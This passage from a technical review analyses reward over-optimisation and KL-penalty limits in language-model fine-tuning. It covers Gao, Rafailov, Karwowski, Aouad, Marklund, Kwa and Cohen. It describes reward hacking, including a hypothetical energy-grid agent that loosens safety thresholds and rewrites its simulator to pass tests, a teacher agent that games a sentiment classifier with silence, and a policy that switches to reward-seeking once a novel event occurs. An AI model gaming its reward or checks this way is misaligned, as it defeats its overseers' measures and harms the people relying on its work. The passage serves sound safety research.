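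At a given divergence, policies trained with the penalty scored higher on the proxy but no higher on the gold model. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings that experimenters choose before training. Even in their unpenalised runs, PPO's limit on each update slowed the policy's drift from the reference. They could not explain why this indirect restraint seemed to cause less over-optimisation than the explicit penalty.

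*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) takes the result to mean that some KL regularisation is needed but its form hardly matters, since stopping at a KL threshold is itself a kind of regularisation. Early stopping is exactly equivalent to a KL penalty for an idealised optimiser that, at each training step, multiplies every response's probability by exp(ηr), where η is a small step size, and renormalises. These steps accumulate as repeated resets do, so k of them give the penalised optimum for β = 1/(kη), and stopping sooner is equivalent to choosing a larger β.

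Ordinary gradient training can produce a very different policy from the penalised optimum at the same divergence. If the policy in the earlier three-response example stores one adjustable score for each response, an average gradient step changes each score in proportion to the response's current probability. The hack starts at a probability of 0.001, so its score barely moves at first. The policy shifts almost entirely to the good response, and true reward passes 0.99 at about 1.2 nats, long before the hack takes over. The penalised optimum at the same divergence (β = 0.8) produces the hack 23% of the time, with a proxy reward of 1.61 and a true reward of almost zero. Early stopping is far better than penalising in this case because training learns rare responses slowly. A language model is less protected, since its responses share weights and a hack learned on one prompt can spread to others.

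Ackermann and colleagues, however, found that periodically resetting the reference policy gave more gold reward than a fixed penalty at about the same proxy reward, and that more training steps between resets improved the trade-off between gold reward and divergence. If regularisation only determined where training stopped, all these runs would have lain on one curve. The curve that Gao and colleagues found is therefore probably specific to their set-up, and other training methods can produce more or less gold reward at the same divergence.

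### Over-optimisation without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. It rearranges the formula for the penalised optimum to express the reward as β·log(π(y)/π₀(y)) plus a constant, then fits the policy so that differences in this implicit reward predict which response people preferred. Because no optimiser queries a reward model on unfamiliar responses, researchers once had some reason to hope that DPO would avoid over-optimisation.

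Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same rise and fall anyway. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven values of β and three losses: DPO's logistic loss, a squared loss (IPO) and a hinge loss (SLiC). GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. As divergence grew, win rates rose and then fell. The formula Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning described these win rates well, although a quadratic in the square root of the divergence fitted about equally well. Runs with loose limits on divergence often peaked after a quarter of a single pass through the data.

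IPO kept the policy closer to the reference than the other two losses did at the same β. It also over-optimised less, and hardly at all in the largest model. The smallest model began to deteriorate almost immediately under all three losses.

Models trained with DPO tend to write longer and longer responses, which could explain their over-optimisation, so Rafailov and colleagues tried a version of the loss that corrects for length. The correction changed the relation between win rate and divergence, but over-optimisation persisted and may have worsened, so the policy could evidently still exploit other features. At small divergences, the corrected model also had a lower win rate than the standard one, although its win rate was higher once the comparison allowed for length.

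They attribute the problem to the fact that many different policies can fit the comparisons equally well. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, one rater prefers the first to the second, and another rater prefers the second to the first. If the reference policy gives those two responses equal probability, any policy that also does so minimises the loss. This includes a policy that gives each of them a probability of one half and a policy that gives nearly all its probability to the third response, which nobody has judged. In a small simulated task, training with each of the three losses moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

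The training statistics were little help in deciding when to stop. With DPO and SLiC, neither the loss nor how accurately the implicit reward predicted preferences had much relation to the win rate. IPO showed a weak relation, but only because larger models had both better training statistics and higher win rates.

### A stopping rule from geometry

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a stopping point that requires no gold standard if we know how wrong the proxy could be. It describes a policy by its occupancy measure, η, which consists of the visit counts introduced earlier, with later visits discounted. The possible occupancy measures form a polytope, a solid with flat faces, and maximising a reward means going as far as possible in that reward's direction while staying inside the polytope.

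Training that starts in the interior can move straight in the proxy's direction, and the true reward also rises if the angle between the two rewards' directions is below 90°. When the path reaches a face, it can only continue along that face in whatever direction still increases the proxy, which may reduce the true reward. Each turn also lowers the proxy gain per unit of distance, so the true reward becomes more likely to fall as optimisation continues.

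Suppose a robot chooses how often to clean the kitchen, x, and how often to vacuum at night, y, each from 0 (never) to 1 (always). The proxy reward is 2x + y, but vacuuming at night wakes the owner, so the true reward is 2x − y. Starting from x = y = 0, training first raises both until x = 1 and y = 0.5, where the true reward is 1.5. The robot now always cleans the kitchen, so it can only gain more proxy reward by vacuuming more. Training ends at x = y = 1, where the true reward falls to 1.

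The stopping rule needs an upper bound, θ, on the angle between the two rewards. Training should stop before the first step from policy π_i to π_{i+1} for which

(J₁(π_{i+1}) − J₁(π_i)) / ‖η_{i+1} − η_i‖ < sin θ · ‖R₁‖,

where J₁ is a policy's expected proxy reward and R₁ is the proxy's direction within the polytope. The left side is the gain per unit of distance, which equals ‖R₁‖ times the cosine of the angle φ between the step and the proxy's direction. The rule therefore stops training when cos φ < sin θ, or equivalently when φ + θ exceeds 90°. Beyond that point, some true reward within θ of the proxy would fall. (The pseudocode in the paper has the inequality the wrong way round.)

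In the robot example, θ is 53°, so sin θ is 0.8. The first stretch runs in the proxy's direction, so its cosine is 1. The turn towards more vacuuming has a cosine of 0.45, which is below 0.8, so the rule stops the robot at a true reward of 1.5.

Now suppose the owner likes a clean floor and doesn't mind noise, with a true reward of 0.4x + 2.2y. This reward is also 53° from the proxy, but on the other side. The rule stops training at the same place, again with a true reward of 1.5, although training to the end would have reached 2.6. The proxy is the same for both owners, so protecting the first leaves the second with 1.1 units less true reward.

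Karwowski and colleagues sampled pairs of reward functions in small simulated environments, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, giving 30,400 data points. True reward peaked and then fell in 19.3% of them. The early-stopping rule prevented every such fall, but it lost between 10% and 44% of reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment. Losses were smaller when θ was small.

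The researchers could calculate θ, the angle between the proxy and true reward functions, because they had built both. Engineers would have to estimate it, either from what they know about the reward model's training or by having experts judge some policies directly. If they overestimate θ, training stops too soon but the guarantee still holds, while underestimating it can allow as much damage as having no stopping rule. Measuring the distance between occupancy measures also takes a lot of computation in large environments, and it isn't clear how to do it accurately for a language model, whose states are all the texts it might have written so far.

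The same geometry gives a theoretical reason to prefer a penalty. Early stopping can only choose a policy that training happens to visit. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the policy with the best worst case, out of all policies, maximises

η_∥ − tan θ · ‖η_⊥‖,

where η_∥ and η_⊥ are the parts of the occupancy measure parallel and perpendicular to the proxy's direction. This penalises movement that earns no proxy reward, and its strength follows from θ instead of trial and error. It is a different penalty from KL divergence, however, and it needs the same unknown angle.

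### How large a budget the data can support

A natural guess is that more feedback justifies a larger budget. Aouad and colleagues make this precise in a model where training amounts to choosing from a list. There are n possible responses, and each has an independent true reward drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each response a candidate with probability p. The training data consists of M comparisons, between pairs chosen with no knowledge of the rewards. The reference policy is reward-blind, meaning that it picks among the candidates without regard to their rewards and therefore earns μ on average. A trained policy sees the comparisons and the candidates, then chooses. If it diverges from the reference policy by at most K nats on average, its expected gain over μ is at most

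σ√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The limit from K is the one derived earlier, which holds even with perfect information. The limit from M comes from counting responses. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and on average at most 2pM of these are candidates for a given prompt. The data gives no information about any other response, so its expected reward remains μ. The policy can therefore do no better than choose the best candidate in the data. The expected maximum of N such normal rewards exceeds μ by at most σ√(2·log N), by the same minimisation that gave the limit from K. The number of candidates in the data is random, which the full proof handles by replacing N with 1 + 2pM.

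To show that a policy can come close to this limit, Aouad and colleagues take about √(2M) responses and compare every pair, which yields a complete ranking. The policy then draws about e^K of the candidates at random and keeps the highest-ranked, much as best-of-n does. When K and p√(2M) are both large, its gain is about

σ√(2·min{K, log(p√(2M))}).

Because log √M is half of log M, the two bounds differ by a factor of about √2 for large M. The same growth holds if raters make random errors that follow the Bradley–Terry model.

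Suppose p = 0.001 and M = 300,000. Then 2pM = 600 and log 601 is about 6.4, so divergence beyond 6.4 nats cannot raise the maximum gain above 3.58σ. Doubling the data adds only 0.7 nats to the useful budget and raises the maximum gain by 5%, to 3.77σ. Doubling the maximum gain would take about 65 trillion comparisons.

These figures are approximate. The proof that a policy can approach the limit requires p√(2M) to be at least 4. Here it is 0.77, and reaching 4 would take 8 million comparisons. With p = 0.01 the condition holds, but the upper bound then suggests a budget of 8.7 nats, while the construction suggests about 2. The value of p, which represents how well comparisons on some prompts carry over to others, is also unknown. Each tenfold change in p moves the budget from the upper bound by about 2.3 nats.

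In the theorem's model, raising K beyond the useful budget does not help, but it does not lower expected true reward either, because the proxy is the average true reward given the data. The falls in true reward seen in practice must come from reward models with errors that this ideal proxy does not have.

The 70-billion-parameter gold model labelled 300 pairs of responses for each of 1,000 prompts, or 300,000 comparisons in all. Aouad and colleagues trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on datasets ranging from 600 comparisons to the full set. They tested each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, using either best-of-n or tilting, which reweights the sampled responses in proportion to exp(r/β). They recorded the highest gold reward that each proxy reached at any strength of optimisation and fitted curves of the form a + b·f(M). The table gives the share of variation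 (R²) that each choice of f explained in four of the ten settings.

| Proxy, labels and method | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, exact, best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion, noisy, best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion, noisy, best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4 billion, exact, tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

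With exact labels, √log M explained 97% to 99% of the variation in every setting. With noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the exact ones, it explained roughly 95% to 96%. The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. They are much weaker evidence for √log M over log M, because the two curves have almost the same shape over this range of M and differ at the midpoint by only about 4% of the total rise. For the two larger proxies with exact labels, √log M fitted significantly better, but log M fitted slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels.

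The fits are for the height of the peak, but an engineer setting a budget needs to know its position, and Aouad and colleagues report no comparable fit for that. They also didn't train a policy, and a budget that suits best-of-n may be much too strict for reinforcement learning.

The model's assumption that gold rewards are normally distributed did not hold on the four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined, where the distributions had longer tails on the low side. This matters little for the upper bound, which only requires extreme high rewards to be no more common than under a normal distribution.

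The independence assumption is much less realistic. If every response's reward were independent of every other's, a reward model could learn nothing about responses outside its training data. But the test prompts were all new, so the proxies succeeded by generalising, and the theoretical model represents this with only a single number, p.

Any well-trained starting model violates the assumption that the reference policy is reward-blind. If such a model answers a question correctly 90% of the time, always giving its most probable answer raises true reward without any comparisons, although the formula allows no gain when M = 0. The limit from M depends on this assumption, so a good starting model may justify a larger budget than the comparisons alone would. The limit from K doesn't depend on it, as long as μ and σ describe the rewards of the reference policy's own responses.

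### Could enough feedback make a limit unnecessary?

Aouad and colleagues note that their model resembles the one in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), which leads to a much more pessimistic conclusion. The main difference is that a response outside the data is average in the first model, whereas an outcome chosen without guidance is usually a disaster in the second.

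Marklund and colleagues consider rewards that depend only on outcomes. The designer fixes a proxy in advance, and the agent then learns how its environment works and finds the policy that maximises the proxy. Their first baseline is the expected true reward of the best policy chosen without knowledge of the environment or the designer's wishes. An untrained robot falls over and lies still, which is useless but safe. Their second baseline is the expected true reward from competently maximising the best reward function chosen without that knowledge. A highly capable robot doing this might change the world beyond recognition. Marklund and colleagues assume that the second baseline is far worse than the first, and call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V† between the two.

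Their main theorem gives the minimum information about the true reward that a proxy must contain to avoid catastrophe. In a simplified case, each outcome is safe with probability q and attainable with probability a, all independently. The proxy must then contain at least

(1/a) · KL(V† ‖ q)

bits, where the second factor is the KL divergence, measured in bits, between two weighted coins that land heads with probabilities V† and q.

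The 1/a can be explained by sorting the outcomes at random into 1/a groups, exactly one of which will turn out to be attainable. The agent will choose the outcome in that group with the highest proxy reward. The designer can't know which group it will be, so the top-ranked outcome in most groups must be safe, and the designer needs separate information for each group.

Suppose one outcome in a thousand is safe, each outcome is attainable with a probability of one in a million, and the agent must end up safe 90% of the time. Each group then needs 8.5 bits, and the total is 8.5 million bits. A comparison between two outcomes chosen in advance supplies at most one bit, so 300,000 comparisons would fall short by a factor of 28.

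Marklund and colleagues suggest far larger totals for realistic agents. They describe a coding agent that runs an energy grid and earns reward for causing few outages and passing simulation tests. The agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger shutdowns and rewrites the simulator, which risks a huge blackout. They argue that specifying one outcome for such an agent might take terabytes, and that a safe proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. But the bound depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how long their descriptions are. If one outcome in a thousand is safe, about ten bits are enough to select a safe one, even if describing it in full would take a terabyte.

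The theorem also assumes, as Aouad and colleagues do, that nothing about one outcome can be inferred from another. Marklund and colleagues relax this by grouping similar outcomes into cells with equal rewards, so what matters is the chance of reaching a cell. They argue that this chance may be no higher than for a single outcome, because similar outcomes should be attainable in the same circumstances. Their conclusion depends mainly on this argument. If a cell contained a billion outcomes, each independently attainable with a probability of one in a million, the agent could almost certainly reach the cell, and the factor of a million would disappear. The theorem therefore doesn't settle the main question, which is whether safety can be taught through a few broad categories.

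The abstract overstates the results by claiming that they apply to any objective that modern industrial development produces. The proof requires an agent that maximises its proxy perfectly over all policies, and the paper's conclusion acknowledges that deployed systems with frozen weights do not explicitly optimise such an objective.

Marklund and colleagues replace the perfect maximiser with a policy that maximises λ times the proxy reward minus the KL divergence from a safe, uninformed reference. This is the usual KL penalty with β = 1/λ. Their theorem, which they call Goldilocks' Law, shows that however few bits of information the designer can supply, optimising some proxy within that limit, at some positive λ, outperforms the reference. The only condition is that some of the best uninformed policies perform better than others in the actual environment. The theorem guarantees that a useful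 amount of optimisation exists for a well-chosen proxy, but not for whichever proxy an engineer happens to have, and it gives no minimum size for the gain.

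## When staying close in KL gives no protection

A limit on KL divergence from the reference policy prevents reward hacking only if the policies within that limit are reasonably safe. There are two reasons to doubt that they are. First, a reward model's errors may occasionally be so large that a policy can exploit them with almost no divergence. Second, the reference policy often only imitates the people whose behaviour the engineers trust, so a policy close to it may still do things those people would never do.

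### Large errors at almost no divergence

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the proxy reward as V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if its tail falls more slowly than any exponential. Formally, exp(at)·F̄(t) must grow without limit for every a > 0, where F̄(t) is the probability of a value above t. A tail of t⁻² meets this definition, but normal and exponential tails do not.

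They prove that if the reference policy's proxy rewards are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, some other policy has a mean proxy reward as high as we like and a divergence as small as we like. To construct it, choose a large t and raise the probability of a reward above t to c/t, multiplying the probability of every response in that region by the same factor. Those responses then add about c or more to the mean. The divergence is at most about

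(c/t) · log(1/F̄(t)).

In a heavy tail, log(1/F̄(t)) grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence shrinks towards zero as t increases, while the gain remains at least c.

Suppose the chance of an error above t is t⁻². An error above one million then has a probability of 10⁻¹². Raising that probability to 10⁻⁵ adds at least 10⁻⁵ × 10⁶ = 10 to the mean. The divergence is

10⁻⁵ × log(10⁻⁵/10⁻¹²) + (1 − 10⁻⁵) × log((1 − 10⁻⁵)/(1 − 10⁻¹²)),

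or about 0.00015 nats. Rarer errors are an even better bargain. Raising the chance of an error above one billion from 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻⁶ adds at least 1,000 for 0.00003 nats. With lighter tails the same gains are expensive: adding 10 to the mean takes at least 7.6 nats if the error has a standard exponential distribution, and 50 if it is standard normal.

The construction also works for a language model, even though it generates one token at a time. The reward depends only on the finished response, so we can make a new policy by multiplying each response's probability under the original policy by a factor that depends only on that response's reward. The KL divergence between the two policies' responses then equals the KL divergence between their reward distributions.

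If the true reward is light-tailed, a policy whose divergence approaches zero cannot average noticeably more true reward than the reference policy. The proxy reward can therefore go to infinity without any gain in true reward, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart. Raising β does not help, because with heavy-tailed rewards the normalising sum Z in the formula for π* is infinite at every β, so the penalised objective has no maximum.

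The name overstates the result. In the worked case, the policy behaves almost exactly like the reference policy 99,999 times in 100,000. The engineers mainly lose the improvement they trained for, unless the rare hacks do enormous harm. Each hack would have to reduce true reward by 100,000 units to lower the average by 1.

### When the error is light-tailed

If the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, Kwa and colleagues prove the opposite: weakening the penalty raises true reward without limit, as long as true reward has no upper bound. The reason is that exp((V + X)/β) splits into exp(V/β) × exp(X/β). The penalised optimum therefore favours high true reward exactly as strongly as it would if the proxy had no error, and the error only adds to the divergence. (Strictly, the tails must fall faster than every exponential, or π* may not exist at small β.)

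Let the true reward V and the error X both be standard normal. At β = 0.5, the mean true reward rises by 2 and the KL divergence is 4 nats, half of which comes from increasing the error. At β = 0.25, the mean true reward rises by 4 and the KL divergence is 16 nats.

The same division appears without a KL penalty if the optimiser picks at random among responses that score at least t. The table gives the average true reward of those responses when V is standard normal, so the average without selection is 0. The error exceeds x with probability x⁻² for x ≥ 1 in the middle column and is standard normal in the last column.

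| Threshold t | True reward, power-law error | True reward, normal error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.84 | 1.75 |
| 10 | 0.21 | 5.1 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 50 |

With the power-law error, mild selection helps and harder selection undoes the benefit, even though the error is independent of quality. A true reward high enough to bring the total to 10 on its own is almost impossible, whereas an error of 10 occurs once in a hundred responses. Nearly every response that passes a high threshold therefore passes because of its error.

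### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

Catastrophic Goodhart can occur in practice only if three conditions hold, all of which are open to doubt: the errors are heavy-tailed, the true reward has a lighter tail, and training finds the policies that the theorem describes.

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, an OpenAssistant model based on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 sequences of up to 133 tokens written by Llama 7B-chat. Pythia's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on Llama's text looked roughly normally distributed. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. The result on Llama's text matters more, since nobody would use a random policy as a reference.

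Sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so the paper also used Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, a method that adjusts tokens to raise a score, to search for high-scoring inputs. The best input scored 2.24, but its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would diverge by 13.35 nats and gain only about 0.026 in reward. The paper is inconsistent about the sign of the starting reward, and with the other sign the gain would be 0.019. With the same divergence, a policy could always answer from the highest-scoring 1 in 630,000 of the reference policy's responses.

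This is decent but incomplete evidence that these two models are hard to exploit at low KL divergence. The tests measured the reward rather than the error, though a light-tailed reward suggests a light-tailed error, since otherwise the extremes of V and X would have to cancel. The search also covered only a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. A model with a limited context window has finitely many inputs, so its rewards are bounded and cannot be strictly heavy-tailed. The theorem matters for such a model only if the largest rewards are big enough for the tail to behave like a heavy one over a wide range.

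In the forum discussion *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a commenter objected to the second condition. They expected true reward to be about as heavy-tailed as error, and argued that without independence almost any outcome is possible. The comparison between tails matters because if true reward V and error X were independent and both had a tail of t⁻², true reward would contribute half of any large total on average, and selecting harder would keep helping. The reply was that error probably has the heavier tail, because Goodhart effects are common and hacking in reinforcement learning often produces very high rewards. That is a reasonable guess about badly built rewards, but some true rewards, such as financial profit, certainly have heavy tails.

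Even if the error's tails are heavy enough to allow an exploit, training still has to find it. A run that samples a billion responses has about one chance in a thousand of seeing an error that occurs once in 10¹² samples. Less extreme errors are easier to find. In the worked case, errors above 1,000 occur once in a million samples. Raising their frequency to 1% adds at least 10 to the mean error, with a KL divergence of only 0.08 nats.

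Kwa and colleagues don't claim that training will end in catastrophic Goodhart. With a fixed β, they think reward and divergence are more likely to both grow, which might let true reward grow too. They are more worried about methods that hold the divergence at a target. Suppose rare hacks already supply 1,000 units of proxy reward and good answers supply 1. To make the hacks more severe without exceeding the target, a policy can either halve their frequency, which loses 500 units, or stop giving good answers, which loses 1. Bounding the reward would remove the incentive to give up good answers for more severe hacks.

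### Independence is the weaker half

The reassuring result for light tails assumes that a reward model's error is independent of the true reward, which is probably false in practice. Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall with proxies of the same general kind as the ones that looked light-tailed here. Kwa and colleagues think this happened because the error and the true reward were dependent, since responses with a large error may also have features that people dislike. Padding is an obvious candidate for such a feature. Kwa and colleagues also allow that OpenAI's reward models might have had heavy tails instead.

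It isn't enough for the error to average zero at every level of quality. In an example from the paper, true reward is standard normal, and the proxy is exact except on mediocre responses, those with V between −1 and 1. There it has a normal error with mean zero and variance 4. Very high scores then come almost entirely from mediocre responses with lucky errors, because a variance of 4 produces far more extreme values than a variance of 1. As the threshold rises, true reward approaches 1 instead of growing without limit. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but a high threshold still favours the best of the mediocre responses.)

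The proof that a KL penalty can fail under heavy tails is stronger than the proof that it succeeds under light tails, because only the second requires independence. Light-tailed scores therefore rule out one way of failing but not the more familiar ones.

### Later tests with heavy-tailed rewards

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) report the most direct later test in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO against a 0.5-billion-parameter proxy reward model and used a stronger 1.7-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. Like Kwa and colleagues, they observe that open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. They therefore made the tails heavy by raising the absolute value of each score to the power 6, 8 or 10 and keeping its sign. This preserves the ranking of responses but, at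 the eighth power, turns a score of 2 into 256 and a score of 3 into 6,561.

With a KL penalty at β = 1 and these transformed rewards, the proxy reward generally kept rising with divergence while the gold reward rose and then collapsed. Zhang and colleagues compared this with penalties based on the Rényi divergence of order α,

(1/(α − 1)) · log E[(π(y)/π₀(y))^α],

where the average is over responses from the reference policy. As α approaches 1 this becomes the KL divergence. Larger orders weigh large probability ratios more heavily, so that the policy in the worked case, 0.00015 nats away in KL, is 4.6 nats away at order 2. For orders from 2 to 10 the gold reward typically rose and levelled off. Adding heavy-tailed noise to the scores, instead of raising them to a power, gave the same pattern.

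The experiment supports the practical worry more than it confirms the theorem. The theorem describes policies that gain proxy reward at almost no divergence, but in these runs the gold reward fell as divergence grew. The comparison also favours the Rényi penalties. For any policy, the Rényi divergence of order 2 or more is at least as large as the KL divergence, so the same β restrains the policy at least as strongly. Multiplying the scores by factors from 2 to 256 also makes a KL penalty at β = 1 very weak. A fair test would tune β separately for each penalty.

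In another experiment, the heavy tails arose from hacking itself. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to attack an 8-billion-parameter reward model by feeding it token numbers directly, without the prompt. Under the KL penalty, the rewards developed a heavier upper tail, and a separate reward model's scores rose and then declined. At orders 2 and 4, both scores rose and levelled off. This answers the objection that heavy tails appear only when experimenters put them there, but the set-up is odd. The two models number their tokens differently, so a sensible answer from Qwen reaches the reward model as garbled text, and staying close to Qwen's normal behaviour means little.

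Best-of-n is less exposed to this problem because it multiplies no response's probability by more than n. Reproducing the ten-million-fold increase in the worked case would take at least ten million draws and about 15 nats of KL. Zhang and colleagues prove that for tails like exp(−t^θ), the proxy gain from best-of-n grows at most roughly as (log n)^(1/θ). This rules out a large proxy gain at negligible KL, but it doesn't ensure that true reward rises too.

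*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) estimated reward tails separately for 500 prompts, with 1,024 responses each, and found that they ranged from light to heavy. This doesn't necessarily contradict the results on Starling, because the paper defines "heavy" differently from Kwa and colleagues. It scales rewards to between 0 and 1 and calls a tail heavy when many responses score close to the maximum, whereas no bounded reward is heavy-tailed under Kwa and colleagues' definition. The variation is still a reason to measure tails prompt by prompt, since a pooled sample may hide a few prompts with extreme rewards.

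### A reference policy that only imitates the trusted one

Bounding the reward rules out heavy tails, but a KL penalty may still fail because of the reference policy. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) examines this problem, assuming a total reward between 0 and 1. Let τ be the trusted policy, such as that of a group of people whose conduct the engineers would accept. The reference policy π₀ is a model trained to predict what those people do. That training makes KL(τ ‖ π₀) small, and the penalty in reinforcement learning makes KL(π ‖ π₀) small. The engineers want KL(π ‖ τ) to be small, but it may be large even when the other two are small.

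Unlike ordinary distances, KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, so A and C can both be near B without being near each other. Suppose people press a certain button once in a billion opportunities, and the imitator gives it a probability of one in a thousand. Measured on the people's behaviour, the imitator is only 0.001 nats from them. A policy that presses the button half the time is 2.8 nats from the imitator but 9.7 nats from the people. If the people never press the button, the policy's divergence from them is infinite, while the other two divergences barely change.

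Cohen and colleagues argue that even a good imitator cannot know that people won't press the button in a new situation. A careful Bayesian reasoner keeps some belief in every hypothesis that the data has not excluded, and gives more belief to simpler ones. One such hypothesis is that these people will carry on as before. Another, which has predicted the data equally well so far, is that they will carry on as before until something new happens, and will then pursue the reward.

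They make this exact for Solomonoff induction, an idealised predictor that considers every computable model and gives each a prior weight of 2^(−L), where L is the length of its program in bits. Take any model and an event E that has never occurred. Write a modified program that copies the model until E occurs and then searches for a policy with nearly maximal reward. The modification lengthens the program by at most

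Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(s) + d

bits, where K is the length of the shortest program that specifies something. U is here the agent's reward function, s is a number that tells the search when its result is good enough, and d is a constant for the search code.

Before E, the original and modified models make identical predictions, so the data don't change their relative weights. When E occurs, the modified models together still hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the predictor's posterior weight. The predictor therefore gives the reward-seeking behaviour at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the reward-seeking policy itself gives it, so the divergence is at most Δ·log 2 nats. (The paper divides by log 2, which gives a looser bound.) If Δ is 50 bits, a KL limit of 35 nats allows the switch to reward-seeking. The same limit covers the rest of the agent's life, because the divergence comes from the switch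 and not from each later action. The agent can imitate π₀ without adding any divergence while it waits for E.

More demonstrations hardly help, because they can only use up the simplest new events. The events that remain take longer to describe, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the length of the shortest remaining description eventually grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. For instance, reaching step 10¹⁰⁰ is a new event with a very short description. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

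Replacing KL divergence with another measure does not necessarily help. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. When a policy is optimised under a limit on this distance, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise reward, even if the reference policy is a perfect copy of the trusted one. A finite KL divergence at least ensures that anything impossible under the reference policy stays impossible.

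### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with Mixtral-8x7B, a language model trained only to predict text. In a conversation between a teacher and a student, an agent wrote the teacher's lines and the unmodified model wrote the student's. The unmodified model was also the reference policy. A sentiment classifier rewarded the agent for each positive reply from the student, on a scale from 0 to 1. Episodes lasted 256 tokens.

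They had trouble tuning an ordinary penalty per token, because once the agent found a good enough strategy, its reward outweighed the penalty, while a stronger penalty kept the agent from learning anything. They therefore built the agent's network so that it could not exceed a total divergence of 10 or 20 nats per episode, and raised the limit gradually during training. They ran three agents at 20 nats and four at 10, and discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it had learned too little.

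With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the classifier scored each empty reply as a neutral 0.5. Empty exchanges take very few tokens, so the teacher could collect many of these rewards in one episode, and it switched from double to single spacing to fit in more. Nearly all of the KL divergence came in the first few replies, because once the transcript showed a pattern of silence, the reference policy also predicted silence. With 10 nats, the teacher tried the same strategy with moderate success.

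GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts and usually preferred the teacher with less optimisation.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy against 20 nats | Reference, 88.7% | Reference, 96.0% |
| Reference policy against 10 nats | Reference, 84.7% | Reference, 71.0% |
| 10 nats against 20 nats | 10 nats, 82.3% | 10 nats, 85.7% |

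Doubling the episode length without raising the budget halved the divergence per token. The share of empty replies stayed about the same at 10 nats and rose at 20. An engineer who monitors only the average divergence per token could therefore miss a policy that has permanently departed from the reference. This is the experiment's most useful practical result, and it doesn't depend on the theory being correct.

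The experiment is weaker evidence that the imitator was at fault. Cohen and colleagues note that e¹⁰ is about 22,000, and consider it implausible that even one in 22,000 training conversations features a teacher who repeatedly answers with silence. If they are right, the agent is further from the people than from their imitator. But nobody counted such conversations, and a large body of training text may include many blank or broken transcripts. The student's replies were also nearly deterministic, which probably made a pattern of silence easier to establish.

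Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment doesn't test whether nearly optimal policies are simple because they are optimal, since silence is simple whether or not it is optimal. They observed that a small KL budget is enough to push a predictive model into a simple pattern that people would dislike.

### How much depends on an ideal predictor

The theorem concerns Solomonoff inductors, which cannot be computed exactly, so no real system is one. Cohen and colleagues accept this as the main limitation of their negative results. They answer that Solomonoff induction formalises extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so its failure should worry anyone whose models are becoming more careful and open-minded.

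I would not put much weight on the size of the bound, however.

The reward-seeking program is short only because it can search through every possible policy, however long that takes. A program that could pursue reward competently on real hardware might be far longer, and the bound would then permit a much larger budget. A neural network may also be unable to represent the modified models. Like the theorem about heavy tails, this one shows that a bad policy exists within the budget, not that training will find it.

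### An imitator that asks for help

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda developed in earlier work. It keeps a set of the most plausible models of the trusted policy and gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any model in the set. These minimums usually sum to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks a person what to do.

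Suppose one model gives three actions probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0, and another gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The imitator gives each action the lower of its two probabilities, which are 0.5, 0.3 and 0, and asks for help with the remaining probability of 0.2. Averaging the two models would instead give the third action a probability of 0.1, which reinforcement learning could then amplify.

If the set contains the true model of the trusted policy, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the trusted policy does. Any policy's KL divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its KL divergence from the trusted policy, so a KL budget measured from the imitator also holds for the trusted policy. This would not otherwise be guaranteed, because KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality. The set contains the true model with probability at least 1 − δ if its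 threshold for including models is below δ times the true model's prior weight.

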